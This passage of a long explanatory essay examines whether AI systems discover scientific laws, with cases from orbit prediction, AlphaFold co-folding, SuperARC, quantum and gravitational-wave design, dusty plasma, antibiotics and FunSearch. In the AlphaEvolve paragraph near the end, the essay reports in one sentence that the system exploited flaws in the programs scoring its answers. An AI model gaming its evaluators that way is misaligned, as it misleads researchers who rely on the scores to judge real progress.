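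A network can work with coordinates directly instead of bins, but then errors accumulate because each prediction becomes part of the input for the next. In Liu and colleagues' first attempt, the simulated planet soon fell into the sun or flew away. They corrected this by adding small random errors to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, direct coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every training set size they tried.

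Even this network did not learn Newton's approach. The remaining obstacle was its context length, the number of past positions it could use. In Newtonian mechanics, two positions are enough to find the next one if the time step Δt is short:

r<sub>next</sub> ≈ 2r<sub>now</sub> − r<sub>previous</sub> + a(Δt)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and a is the acceleration caused by the sun's pull. A network that receives only two positions therefore has to compute something equivalent to the force, while one that receives 100 can fit an ellipse through them and continue along the curve.

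Liu and colleagues looked inside both networks for the force and for the ellipse's dimensions, again using weighted sums.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Changing one setting moved the network from a Kepler-like method to a Newton-like one. The Kepler-like network predicted more accurately, because a curve through 100 points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them.

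Two features of the experiment make the Newton-like result less impressive. First, the equation above can be rearranged to give the acceleration from three successive positions by simple arithmetic, so a network that accurately predicts the third position from the first two has almost computed the force already. Second, the problem was easier than the original one because every sun in Liu and colleagues' simulations pulled equally strongly, whereas the heaviest suns in Vafa and colleagues' simulations had ten times the mass of the lightest. When the suns' masses vary, a network would need at least three positions, because two show how fast a planet is moving but not how strongly its sun pulls.

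### Choosing a bias before anyone knows the law

Liu and colleagues chose a context of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's equations. If they had kept the most accurate network, they would have chosen the one that fits ellipses. Researchers studying an unknown law could judge the networks only by their accuracy, which in this case would have led them to choose the wrong one.

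Physicists have general reasons to try a short context anyway. Many physical laws are local in time, which means that the present state alone determines what happens next. This assumption is much weaker than knowing the law of gravity. According to Vafa and colleagues, a team led by Lemos assumed more in 2023, when it recovered the law of gravity from a network with Newton's laws of motion built in.

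But locality helps only if the measurements capture the whole state. A cell's response to a drug may depend on genes that an earlier infection switched off. If nobody measured those genes, a long record of the cell's behaviour could partly make up for the missing measurements. Limiting a network to the last two measurements would then remove useful information.

Researchers could instead train several networks with different biases and compare them in conditions unlike the training data. For example, if a second star passes close to a planet, the planet's path is no longer an ellipse, but someone who knows the force law can add the second star's pull and calculate the new path. Liu and colleagues speculate that Newton-like networks will do better in such unfamiliar conditions.

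### Changing the protein under the predictor

AlphaFold 3, a later version of the program that Krenn and colleagues called an oracle, also predicts how a protein binds a ligand, a smaller molecule such as a drug. On a standard benchmark, it put the ligand within 2 ångströms (0.2 billionths of a metre) of its true position about 81% of the time, compared with 38% for the best earlier method.

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, by disrupting the site where a protein binds its ligand. In one test, they replaced the 11 amino acids in the protein CDK2 that touch its ligand ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells. They used a separate physics simulation to estimate how likely ATP was to stay bound.

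| Replacement | Chance of ATP being bound, in the simulation | What the programs predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All four put ATP in its site |
| Glycine, which has almost no side chain | 42% | All four kept it there |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water | 0% | Two kept it fully inside; the others moved it but kept it close |
| Amino acids with opposite properties | 0% | All four kept it in the original site |

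The programs' prediction for the glycine replacement is defensible, because ATP can still bind to the protein's backbone. The other two replacements fill or disrupt the site so thoroughly that nothing should bind, and several of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

The programs' training data had included CDK2 with ATP, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on MEK1, a protein bound to a drug-like molecule that was not in that data. Three of the four programs again left the ligand almost where it had been, whatever the replacement. The researchers then tested AlphaFold 3 alone on 285 protein-ligand complexes. Among its high-confidence predictions, 78% were correct for the unaltered proteins, and between 42% and 52% still had the ligand in its original position after the binding sites were altered. AlphaFold 3 therefore responded to the change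 in a fair number of cases, but not in most of those it had originally predicted correctly.

Masters and colleagues also altered ligands. They added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which gradually destroys its ability to bind. Chai-1 moved the glucose away after the first addition, which they describe as the expected response. But in their own simulation, glucose with one methyl group still had an 81% chance of being bound, and binding collapsed only with the second. So a model's prediction can change when the molecule changes without following the physics.

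The programs' input is part of the explanation. Most of them look up related proteins in databases, and a protein with 11 of its several hundred amino acids replaced still has the same relatives. The search may return exactly the same information as before, which gives the network strong evidence for the old answer. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* reports a similar problem with the predicted shapes of the proteins themselves.

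These programs can still be useful. According to *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, searches for new ligands have found molecules of similar number and quality with AlphaFold 2's structures as with experimental ones. Those searches used separate software with physics-inspired scoring to predict which molecules would bind. A program that has learned which proteins resemble each other can give a chemist a good starting structure, but it is unlikely to reveal the laws of binding.

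### Asking for the shortest formula

In *SuperARC* (2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues tested general language models more directly by asking them to compress data. Hector Zenil, who led the work, says in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) that compression is "basically the history of science". The researchers wanted a test that did not depend on human knowledge, so they gave the models short sequences of 0s and 1s and asked for a formula that would reproduce each one.

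A correct answer can simply copy the sequence, list the positions of the 1s, or do something more interesting. The score is

φ = δ<sub>1</sub>ρ<sub>1</sub> + δ<sub>2</sub>ρ<sub>2</sub>/10 + δ<sub>3</sub>ρ<sub>3</sub>/100

Here ρ<sub>1</sub> is the share of answers that are correct and more interesting, ρ<sub>2</sub> is the share that correctly list positions, and ρ<sub>3</sub> is the share that copy. Each δ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how simple the formulas are compared with the sequences. A perfect score is 1.

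| Language model | Its answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4.5 | All position lists | 0.042 |
| o1-mini | 64% position lists, the rest wrong | 0.034 |
| Claude 3.7 | 81% position lists, the rest wrong | 0.033 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% more interesting, 14% position lists, the rest wrong | 0.033 |
| DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral | All copies | 0.007 |
| ChatGPT-5, ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5, Grok 4.1 | All wrong | 0.000 |

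Zenil told Nautilus that newer models do worse because companies optimise them for human-centred tests. The published ranking has no models from 2026, but the team plans to add new ones to a public table.

The scores are weak evidence about whether language models can find laws. ChatGPT-4.5 ranked first among the language models with a δ of 0.419, while models that copied had a δ of at least 0.71. But by the test's measure, ChatGPT-4.5's position lists were roughly twice as complex as the sequences they described, so it had made the data longer. The scoring rule also gives copies the lowest weight, although a copy is about the shortest possible description of a sequence with no pattern.

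The scores of zero are also puzzling, because any of these models could have been right every time by repeating the question. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues deliberately used as minimal a prompt as possible, and the newer models may have attempted real formulas and got them wrong. Scores rose sharply when the test included sequences of ordinary whole numbers. The researchers attributed this to memory and based the ranking on binary sequences alone.

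The ranking gives a perfect score to the researchers' own method, which combines a stored table of short programs with standard statistics. The ranking is not an independent test, because the same method measures the complexity of everyone else's answers, and the researchers say it excels "by design". King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025) reports that Zenil founded a company that applies what it calls superintelligence to healthcare. Zenil has become less dismissive of language models, telling Nautilus that the people who expected intelligence to come from pattern matching and more data were "more right" than he had believed. But he credits recent successes in mathematics to systems that combine language models with symbolic tools.

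### Telling a missing law from a missed one

When researchers fail to find a law in a network, either the law is absent or their method could not detect it. The orbit network shows how easily a method can miss what a network represents. It predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999, so it must have represented them accurately somewhere. Yet Liu and colleagues could recover them from the bins with an R² of only 0.86. They searched only the network's first stage, and only for weighted sums, so much of the information was probably there in another form. This weakens their explanation that the network could not compute forces because it had no good map of space.

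The inductive bias probe can also miss what a model has learned. A transformer with no training on Othello games scored 0.71 for R-IB and 0.84 for D-IB, and one trained on millions of games did no better, scoring 0.70 and 0.62. But after both were fine-tuned to judge which colour had more pieces on the board, the one trained on games was right 96% of the time and the other 75%. Training on games had therefore given the transformer useful information about the board, which the probe did not detect.

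Vafa and colleagues write that networks with better probe scores learn such tasks better. They report a strong correlation but give only its size, not its sign, and their tables imply that it is negative. Networks with higher values of R-IB/(1 − D-IB), their combined measure of the two scores, tended to be less accurate on all three tasks. Much of this pattern comes from a single untrained network, and ten networks are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

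Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a network uses a quantity because they can read it from the network. Liu and colleagues could read the force from their Newton-like network, but the network may not use it to predict the orbit. To find out, someone would have to change the numbers that represent the force and see whether the predicted orbit bends as Newton's law requires.

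The force experiments are the best evidence that the orbit network lacked a usable law, because they tested what it did and included a method that succeeded. They cannot rule out that the network contains some trace of the law it doesn't use, which researchers might find by studying its internals. It would also help to test the inductive bias probe on a network that does contain the law, such as Liu and colleagues' Newton-like network. If that network scored badly, the probe would probably be at fault.

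## Cases from the natural sciences

In the following cases, researchers used AI to look for answers that nobody knew beforehand. Readers can compare the cases by the size of the search space, the short statement that came out of the search, whether a machine or a person wrote that statement, and whether anyone tested it on new data.

### Designing quantum experiments

Mario Krenn began using computers to design experiments as a student in Vienna, when his group could not find an arrangement of equipment to produce a particular quantum effect. According to stol.it, he described the available components mathematically, spent a few hours writing a search program and left it running overnight. By morning it had found an arrangement that worked. Understanding such results could take longer. Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived* describes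 Krenn in early 2016, poring over printouts from his program MELVIN. One design made so little sense to him that he suspected a bug.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* explains how a later program, PyTheus, searches. PyTheus represents an optical experiment as a graph, whose points and connecting lines stand for things such as beam splitters and the paths of photons. It starts with a graph general enough to cover every experiment of a given size. It calculates how far the graph's output is from the desired quantum state, then repeatedly adjusts the graph to bring the difference to zero.

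Krenn's student Sören Arlt used PyTheus to look for a better way to do entanglement swapping. Two photons are entangled when they share a single quantum state, and physicists once assumed that this required them to start out in the same place. In 1993 Anton Zeilinger and his colleagues proposed entanglement swapping, in which they would make two entangled pairs and measure one photon from each pair together. This would leave the other two photons entangled even though they had never interacted.

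PyTheus returned a simpler arrangement that looked nothing like Zeilinger's, and Krenn was convinced it was wrong. His team eventually identified the principle behind it as multiphoton interference, an idea from another field, and confirmed with a separate mathematical analysis that the design should work. In December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University built the experiment, and it worked.

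### Gravitational-wave detectors

LIGO, the observatory that first detected gravitational waves in 2015, sends laser light down two four-kilometre arms at right angles. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a search for more sensitive detector layouts.

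One laser, two light detectors and three mirrors or beam splitters (which divide a beam in two) can be arranged in 3,420 ways. Five mirrors or beam splitters allow about 2.6 million layouts, and eight allow more than a billion. Each layout also has continuous settings, such as how much light each mirror reflects. These counts leave out layouts in which light travels round a ring, although one of the best designs contains a ring.

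The search worked as follows:

1. Krenn and his colleagues simulated a grid of beam splitters, each surrounded by four mirrors. A mirror that lets all the light through has no effect, so changing the settings can also change the layout. A grid of three by three has up to 187 adjustable numbers, and one of five by five has 463.
2. A standard simulator calculated each design's sensitivity at 100 frequencies. Designs lost points if they sent too much laser power through a mirror or into a detector.
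3. A program called Urania kept a pool of thousands of designs, many of them random at first. It ran 1,000 optimisations at once, choosing good designs more often than poor ones and adding small random changes to escape dead ends.
4. Urania also removed parts that made no difference to the sensitivity.

When step 2 used fewer than 100 frequencies, the search produced designs that would be of little use in a real detector because they were extremely sensitive only at the frequencies being scored.

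For comparison, Krenn and his colleagues optimised more than 50 settings of LIGO Voyager, a planned next-generation detector, for each type of signal, so a new design could outperform it only by having a better layout. After about 1.5 million processor-hours, at least 50 designs had done so (the paper's text gives a total of 50, but its breakdown by type of signal adds up to 59). The best design for supernovae was on average 1.6 times as sensitive as Voyager, which would let it observe about four times the volume of space. The best design for the aftermath of neutron-star collisions was on average 4.1 times as sensitive.

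### Working out why the detectors function

Rana Adhikari, who led the team that optimised LIGO in the mid-2000s, told Quanta Magazine that the first designs were a mess that people could not understand. So he and his colleagues simplified the best ones by hand. They removed parts that had little effect, replaced some groups of mirrors with single mirrors and optimised what was left. In the design for neutron-star collisions, they gave up half the sensitivity to get a simpler layout.

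LIGO has one laser, whose light divides at the corner where the arms meet. Most of the new designs the researchers examined have two lasers, which send light into the arms from their far ends, and the beams meet at a beam splitter in the corner. If the two lasers are exactly out of step, their light leaves the beam splitter's two exits with opposite signs, but the gravitational-wave signal leaves both exits with the same sign. Placing a mirror over one exit then makes the laser light cancel at the other while the signals add together. This principle can be stated briefly, and an engineer could use it in a different detector.

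The design for supernovae contains a pair of mirrors weighing only 10 grams each, light enough for the laser beam to push them noticeably. To test whether this push mattered, Krenn and colleagues reran the simulation with infinitely heavy mirrors. The signal was then amplified about a thousand times less, which showed that the design relies on the push to amplify it.

The all-purpose design took months to understand. It adds a three-kilometre path for the light between the main instrument and the detector. Adhikari's team concluded that the design probably reduces quantum noise by a method that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment. Adhikari estimates that LIGO would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive all along if its builders had known of the design.

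Krenn and Champion later described what seems to be the same project, and said that half a year of analysis had failed to reveal the general idea. The two accounts can both be right, because the 2023 paper explains three designs in detail and identifies some tricks that several designs share, but gives no single principle behind all of them. The detectors are therefore weaker evidence of machine discoveries that people can't understand than Krenn's warnings suggest, although experts took a long time to understand even three of them.

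All the evidence that the detectors work comes from simulations. The first simplified versions had too much thermal noise, so the team optimised them again with the mirrors farther apart. The all-purpose design would still need better mirror coatings to achieve its full gain at low frequencies.

### The limits of a simulator

In September 2026 Klimesch and colleagues reviewed this way of designing experiments in *Nature* (*Designing physics experiments with artificial intelligence*). Researchers have also used the method to improve fusion reactors and to find new ideas for particle detectors, according to stol.it. Philipp Haslinger, who directs the electron microscopy centre at TU Wien, expects it to find microscope designs that people would probably never have thought of. Krenn says he sometimes, but not always, sees the idea behind a design quickly.

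People still have to specify the goal and the constraints, such as a maximum cost, as Infobae also reports. They also need a reliable simulator, which calculates the consequences of laws that people have already written down. A search that relies on a simulator can find a surprising use for those laws, as the detector search did, but it can't find a law that the simulator lacks. An experiment built to the new design might still reveal such a law.

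### Programs that cover a whole family of experiments

A design for one experiment doesn't show a physicist how to build the next larger one. Arlt, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models*, trained a model to write a short Python program that produces a design for an experiment of any size. They call this meta-design and compare it to drawing polygons. A program that repeats "draw a line, then turn left by 360/N degrees" N times can draw a regular polygon with any number of sides.

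The targets were families of quantum states. Each state in the GHZ family, for example, combines two possibilities, one with all the photons in mode 0 and one with all of them in mode 1. The smallest state in the family has four photons, the next six and the next eight. A program for the family places sources of photon pairs where the photons' paths cross, and a loop adds more sources as the number of photons grows.

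It is hard to work out which program produces a given family, but easy to run a program and see which states it produces. Arlt and colleagues used this difference to create training data:

1. They generated random programs, each containing the number N.
2. They simulated each program's experiments for N = 0, 1 and 2, which gave three quantum states.
3. They trained a language model on 56 million of these examples, with the three states as the input and the program as the correct output.
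4. They gave the trained model the first three states of a family that interests physicists. In four hours, it wrote between 800 and 2,500 candidate programs.
5. They ran the candidates for N = 0 to 4 and kept the one that produced the most correct states in a row.

The model never received the states for N = 3 and N = 4, so they test whether a program has captured the general rule. Arlt and colleagues tried 20 families. People had already written a general rule for four of them, and nobody knew whether the other 16 had one.

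| Best program | Families with a known rule | Families without one |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for every state tested | 4 | 2 |
| Correct only for the first three states | 0 | 6 |
| Wrong within the first three states | 0 | 8 |

One of the two new rules covers the spin-½ states, in which no two neighbouring particles both point up. Physicists had seen such states in experiments with atoms but did not know how to build the whole family from photons. The three examples the model received combine 5, 8 and 13 arrangements of the photons, and its program continued the pattern correctly. The other rule covers states from the Majumdar-Ghosh model, which describes a chain of quantum magnets.

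The University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* describes the system's output as "reusable rules" that researchers can examine and apply to new problems. That is a fair description of the six successes, because a physicist can read the loop, see which group of sources it repeats and try to prove that the pattern continues for ever. With each program, researchers also avoid running a new search for every larger state, which would soon require too much computation.

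Reading the programs requires care, though. For a family called the Dyck 1 states, the best program matched all three examples but left out terms in later states. It also included crystals that contributed nothing. Arlt and colleagues point out that any finite list of examples can continue in more than one way, so the program had done the task it was trained for without finding the intended rule. They suggest that some of the unintended families such programs produce might also interest physicists. Other failures may have been unavoidable, because the photon sources and the number of photons allowed may not be enough to produce the target states.

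Meta-design comes closest of these cases to step 3 of the hopeful argument, because the machine itself wrote a short general statement in the form of a program. But the program only specifies where to put the sources, without explaining why they produce the right state. Arlt and colleagues write that it is easy to uncover the principles in the programs, and their diagrams of the two new rules show clear repeating patterns. They did not test whether other physicists could learn a rule from its program and use it.

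### Forces between grains of dust

The design searches relied on known physics, but *Learning force laws in many-body systems* (Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues, 2023) studied dusty plasma, whose forces physicists know only approximately. A dusty plasma is an electrically charged gas with small solid particles floating in it, like the material in Saturn's rings. Yu and colleagues suspended 9 to 18 plastic beads, each about a hundredth of a millimetre wide, in argon plasma above a metal electrode.

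Each bead picks up a negative charge of about 10,000 electrons, so the beads repel one another. The plasma partly screens this charge, which weakens the repulsion at longer distances. Positive ions also stream downwards past each bead and gather underneath it. The ions under a higher bead may attract a lower bead, but the higher bead is not pulled equally towards the lower one. The forces between two beads therefore need not be equal and opposite, whereas in empty space they would be.

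Yu and colleagues measured these forces in five steps:

1. They recorded the beads' positions in three dimensions 200 times a second. The recording of 15 beads lasted about 49 seconds.
2. They assumed that each bead's horizontal acceleration was the sum of three effects: forces from the other beads, a force from the surroundings and drag from the gas.
3. They assigned a separate neural network to each effect and gave it only relevant information. The network for the force between two beads received their horizontal distance, their heights and a number indicating each bead's size. Heavier beads float lower, so a bead's average height could serve as that number.
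4. They trained the three networks together until their combined output matched the measured accelerations.
5. They tested the networks on parts of the recordings left out of the training.

The assumptions in steps 2 and 3 reduced the search space. If the force on one of 15 beads could depend in any way on the positions of all of them, a table with only ten values for each of the 45 coordinates would need 10<sup>45</sup> entries. The force between two beads depends on only five numbers, so the same kind of table would need 100,000 entries.

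The predictions were very accurate, with an R² above 0.99 in all five experiments. But this R² measures only how well the networks predicted the total force, and they could have divided that force wrongly among the three effects. Yu and colleagues therefore estimated each bead's mass once from the drag and once from the forces between beads, and the two estimates agreed well.

The networks returned numbers, and people chose the formula. Instead of searching for a new one with symbolic regression, Yu and colleagues fitted the standard expression for a screened electric force between two beads at the same height:

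F = (A/ρ)(1/ρ + 1/λ)e<sup>−ρ/λ</sup>

Here ρ is the distance between the beads, A depends on their charges, and λ is the screening length, which determines how quickly the force fades. Physicists usually assume that λ depends only on the plasma. Yu and colleagues found that λ was greater for larger beads and varied by almost a factor of three.

The charges were also unexpected. According to the standard theory, a bead's charge should grow as the cube root of its mass, so a bead eight times as heavy should have twice the charge. In the experiments, the charge grew as the mass to a power between 0.30 and 0.80, and the power rose with the gas pressure. At a power of 0.80, a bead eight times as heavy would have more than five times the charge.

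To check that the method had not created this result, Yu and colleagues simulated beads that obeyed the cube-root rule. The networks recovered the beads' masses and charges accurately, so the departure from the rule in the real data is probably genuine. The apparent effect of bead size on λ is less certain, because it may come partly from fitting a formula that ignores the ions beneath the beads. In the simulation, these ions made λ look 35% shorter, and in the experiment the standard formula differed systematically from the measured force.

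Yu and colleagues cannot explain the behaviour of the charges. Collisions between ions and gas atoms are the obvious explanation, because they become more frequent as the pressure rises, but they should push the power below one third. Physicists have used the networks to find a specific failure of an existing theory, but they will have to develop the new theory themselves.

Yu and colleagues built Newton's second law into their model, so the networks had to learn only the sizes of the forces. This was more help than the orbit predictor had received. Researchers could not provide as much help where the equation of motion is unknown, as in most of cell biology.

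### A class of antibiotics

In 2019 researchers at MIT used a neural network to find that halicin, a molecule once investigated as a diabetes drug, kills drug-resistant bacteria. Wong and colleagues wanted to find whole classes of antibiotics rather than single molecules, so in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2023) they tried to identify which part of a molecule led a network to predict that it would work.

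Researchers first tested 39,312 compounds for activity against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and for harm to human cells. They used the results to train graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds. The networks then scored more than 12 million other compounds. A search program cut atoms and bonds from the promising ones, and the network scored what remained. A small fragment that still scored highly was a likely reason for the prediction, and compounds with the same fragment formed a possible class.

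Wong and colleagues tested 283 of the compounds in the laboratory, and the ones that worked were more common in the classes picked out by these fragments. One class killed *S. aureus* strains that resist the antibiotic methicillin and reduced infections in mice. *'Explainable' AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (2023), a summary of the research, also reports activity against other Gram-positive bacteria, a group with thick cell walls.

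Methods for explaining a network's predictions can be unreliable, but here the laboratory tests provided a separate check. The active compounds clustered around the fragments, which would have been unexpected if the fragments were meaningless.

The fragment is a short statement of which molecules are likely to work, but it doesn't explain how they kill bacteria, and the networks had no data about that. In the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong said there is "pretty strong evidence" that the compounds disrupt the proton motive force, a gradient across the bacterial membrane that cells need to make ATP. The compounds do this without much damage to human membranes. As in the dusty plasma case, people had to explain the pattern.

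Twelve million compounds are far too many to test in a laboratory but few enough for a network to score one by one. Chemists have estimated there could be as many as 10<sup>60</sup> small drug-like molecules, so the search covered only a tiny part of what might exist.

### Large searches with no new principle

Some of the largest searches have not produced short statements. *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026) describes GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that looks for stable crystals. It proposed 2.2 million new materials and predicted that 380,000 of them would be stable enough to be useful candidates for technology. Kohli, who set up the company's science programme, says this was equivalent to 800 years of progress.

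The laws that determine whether a crystal is stable were already known. Kohli explains that simulating them takes a lot of computation, and that GNoME learned to approximate the results quickly. GNoME therefore expanded a short description, the laws, into a very long list of candidate materials, which is the reverse of compression. The list could be extremely valuable for developing better batteries, although laboratories must first make the materials and measure their properties. Kohli writes that AI is bringing new levels of understanding to materials science, but this example shows only that AI can produce many more candidate materials.

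Machine learning can also produce a formula that people can read but not explain. The physicist Kyle Cranmer and his collaborators used it to find an equation that predicts the density of clumps of dark matter, the unseen material that makes up most of the universe's mass, from the properties of nearby clumps. The equation fitted the data better than one written by people, but Cranmer told Quanta Magazine that it was "lacking the story about how you get there". Such a formula may at least give theorists a definite result to derive, as Kepler's laws did for Newton.

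### Who wrote the statement, and who tested it

The five main cases differ most in who wrote the short statement and how strongly someone tested it.

| Case | Size of the space | Short statement | Who wrote it | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entanglement swapping | No published count | Multiphoton interference can entangle photons that never met | People | A laboratory built it |
| Gravitational-wave detectors | More than a billion layouts with eight elements | Send light into the arms from their far ends | People | Simulation only |
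| Meta-design | All programs up to 640 symbols long | A program for each of six families | Machine | Simulation of two further states per family |
| Dusty plasma | All force laws with the allowed inputs | Charge can grow faster with mass than theory predicts | People | Unused parts of the recordings, and a simulated check |
| Antibiotics | More than 12 million compounds | Molecules with a certain fragment tend to kill *S. aureus* | Machine found the fragment; people explained its effect | Bacteria and mice |

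In three of the five cases, people wrote the statement after studying the machine's output, and they were unusually well prepared to do so. Adhikari had spent years improving LIGO, and his team could connect a strange design with decades-old Russian theory. A group without that knowledge might have found the same design and learned nothing from it. These cases therefore can't show how much a typical scientist would understand, or whether a machine could have supplied the explanation alone.

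These cases also don't show how often such searches succeed. If 200 laboratories look for a principle and only the ten that find one publish, their papers look the same as if only ten laboratories had tried and all had succeeded. Researchers can also select within a single project. Krenn and colleagues chose which of their 50 or more detectors to explain, and nobody knows whether the others would be as easy to understand.

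Arlt and colleagues' work on meta-design is unusual because they chose all 20 families before training the model and then reported every result. The model found the known rule for all four families that had one, but it found a rule for only two of the 16 families where nobody had one. A paper about those six successes alone would have suggested that the method nearly always works.

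## Cases from mathematics and theoretical physics

In mathematics, a proof shows that a machine's answer is right, whereas in the natural sciences people need an experiment or a simulator to check it. A computer can check a proof line by line even if no person has followed it, so mathematicians can be almost certain that a result is true while having little idea why.

### A proof too long to read

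The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border match. Francis Guthrie suggested it in 1852. There are infinitely many maps, so nobody could prove it by colouring them all. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken replaced the infinite list with a finite one. They supposed that some maps need five colours, and considered the smallest of them:

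1. Such a map must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a list of nearly 2,000.
2. If a map that needs five colours contains any arrangement on the list, then a smaller map also needs five colours.
3. So the smallest map isn't the smallest, which is a contradiction, and no map needs five colours.

A person can follow this outline in a minute, but confirming step 2 for every arrangement on the list took a computer more than a thousand hours, and no person could repeat the work. Other mathematicians later cut the list to 633 arrangements, but nobody has found a proof short enough for a person to check without a computer.

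The mathematician William Thurston wrote in 1994 that few people had doubted the four-color theorem. In his view, its computer-assisted proof was controversial because mathematicians wanted to understand why the theorem was true as well as know that it was.

### What a proof checker guarantees

A formal proof includes every step, even those mathematicians usually leave for readers to fill in, and each line follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. In 2005 Georges Gonthier used a program called Coq to complete a formal proof of the four-colour theorem, including the part done by computer. Most of the recent work uses Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems write formal proofs.

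For example, to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone starts with two even numbers, written as m + m and n + n. They propose m + n as half of the total and use the rules of addition to show that (m + m) + (n + n) equals (m + n) + (m + n). A small program at the core of Lean, called the kernel, checks each step, so mathematicians need to trust the kernel but not whoever wrote the proof.

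Lean guarantees only that the formal statement is true, so people still have to check that it means what they intended. For natural numbers, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. Someone who forgot this could state a theorem about subtraction that looks right but means something else, and Lean would accept a correct proof of it.

Finding proofs is much harder than checking them. If a program can choose among ten moves at each step, there are 10<sup>50</sup> possible sequences of 50 moves. Ju and Dong (2026), in a review of AI for mathematics, write that programs from the mid-twentieth century automated formal logic but could not handle so many possibilities. Machine learning has since revived the effort. As recently as December 2024, *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* described the success of language models that write ordinary, informal mathematics as mostly limited to high-school problems.

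### Programs that mathematicians can read

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in December 2023, searches for programs that produce answers rather than for the answers themselves. Its best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of strings of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three strings form a line. Three strings form a line if, in every position, their digits are either all the same or all different, as in 00, 01 and 02. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be. With eight digits, there are 6,561 strings and 2<sup>6561</sup> possible collections, a number with almost 2,000 digits.

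FunSearch works in a loop:

1. People write a program that gives every string a priority. It goes through the strings from the highest priority to the lowest and adds each one to the collection unless it would complete a line. They leave only the rule for setting priorities open.
2. FunSearch shows a language model two of the best rules so far and asks for a better one.
3. It runs the new rule and measures the resulting cap set. Rules that crash or take too long are thrown away.
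4. It keeps the good rules in several separate groups, so that one early success doesn't take over the search, and returns to step 2.

Within about a million attempts, FunSearch found a cap set (a set in which no three strings form a line) of 512 eight-digit strings. The largest known before had 496. Anyone can verify the result with a computer by checking, for each of the 130,816 pairs of strings, that the one string that would complete a line is not in the set.

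The mathematicians also learned from reading the programs. In a related problem with strings of twelve digits, they noticed that one program treated the positions as four groups of three, and that rotating the digits within a group left its solution unchanged, a symmetry nobody had asked for. They then restricted the search to solutions with similar symmetries, which made the space small enough to search for longer strings. This showed that the largest cap sets grow at least as fast as about 2.2202<sup>n</sup>, up from the previous record of 2.2180<sup>n</sup>. The best proven upper limit is about 2.756<sup>n</sup>, so the main question is far from settled. But the mathematicians took an idea from a machine's program and used it to find something new, as step 4 of the hopeful argument requires.

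AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses a similar loop with stronger language models and can rewrite whole programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. Anyone can check the new method by working through the algebra, but it is a list of products that doesn't explain why 48 are enough. When Terence Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems later that year, they found it was also good at exploiting flaws in the programs that scored its answers. The search for gravitational-wave detectors had the same problem when it scored designs at too few frequencies.

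### A short formula for gluons

Gluons are the particles that carry the force holding quarks together. For any collision between gluons, physicists calculate a scattering amplitude, which gives the probability of each outcome. The standard method adds up contributions from all the ways the particles could interact. For n gluons, the number of terms is on the order of n!, which is 720 when n is six. Sometimes nearly all the terms cancel. In 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor found a formula with a single term for collisions in which two gluons have negative helicity (a measure of how a particle spins relative to its motion) and the rest have positive helicity.

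Physicists had often presumed that the tree amplitude is zero when only one gluon has negative helicity. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) found that it can be nonzero when the gluons' momenta line up in a way they call half-collinear. The usual argument relies on choosing a convenient reference direction, and that choice breaks down in this case. According to *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* (2026), physicists had already conjectured that the amplitude is nonzero in such special configurations.

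Guevara and colleagues first worked out the amplitude for up to six gluons as a sum of products of signs, each +1 or −1. The sums grew quickly with the number of gluons. The researchers then looked at a smaller region, in which one incoming gluon decays into all the others. There, each sum reduces to a product with few factors.

| Gluons | Terms in the general sum | Factors in the product |
|---|---|---|
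| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 6 | 32 | 4 |

The formula for any number of gluons n in this region is

A = ½(s<sub>2</sub> + t<sub>2</sub>) × ½(s<sub>3</sub> + t<sub>3</sub>) × … × ½(s<sub>n−1</sub> + t<sub>n−1</sub>)

where every s and t is +1 or −1, depending on the momenta. Each factor is therefore 1, 0 or −1, and so is the whole amplitude. A reader can see at once that the amplitude vanishes whenever any s and its partner t have opposite signs, which would be very hard to see from 32 terms.

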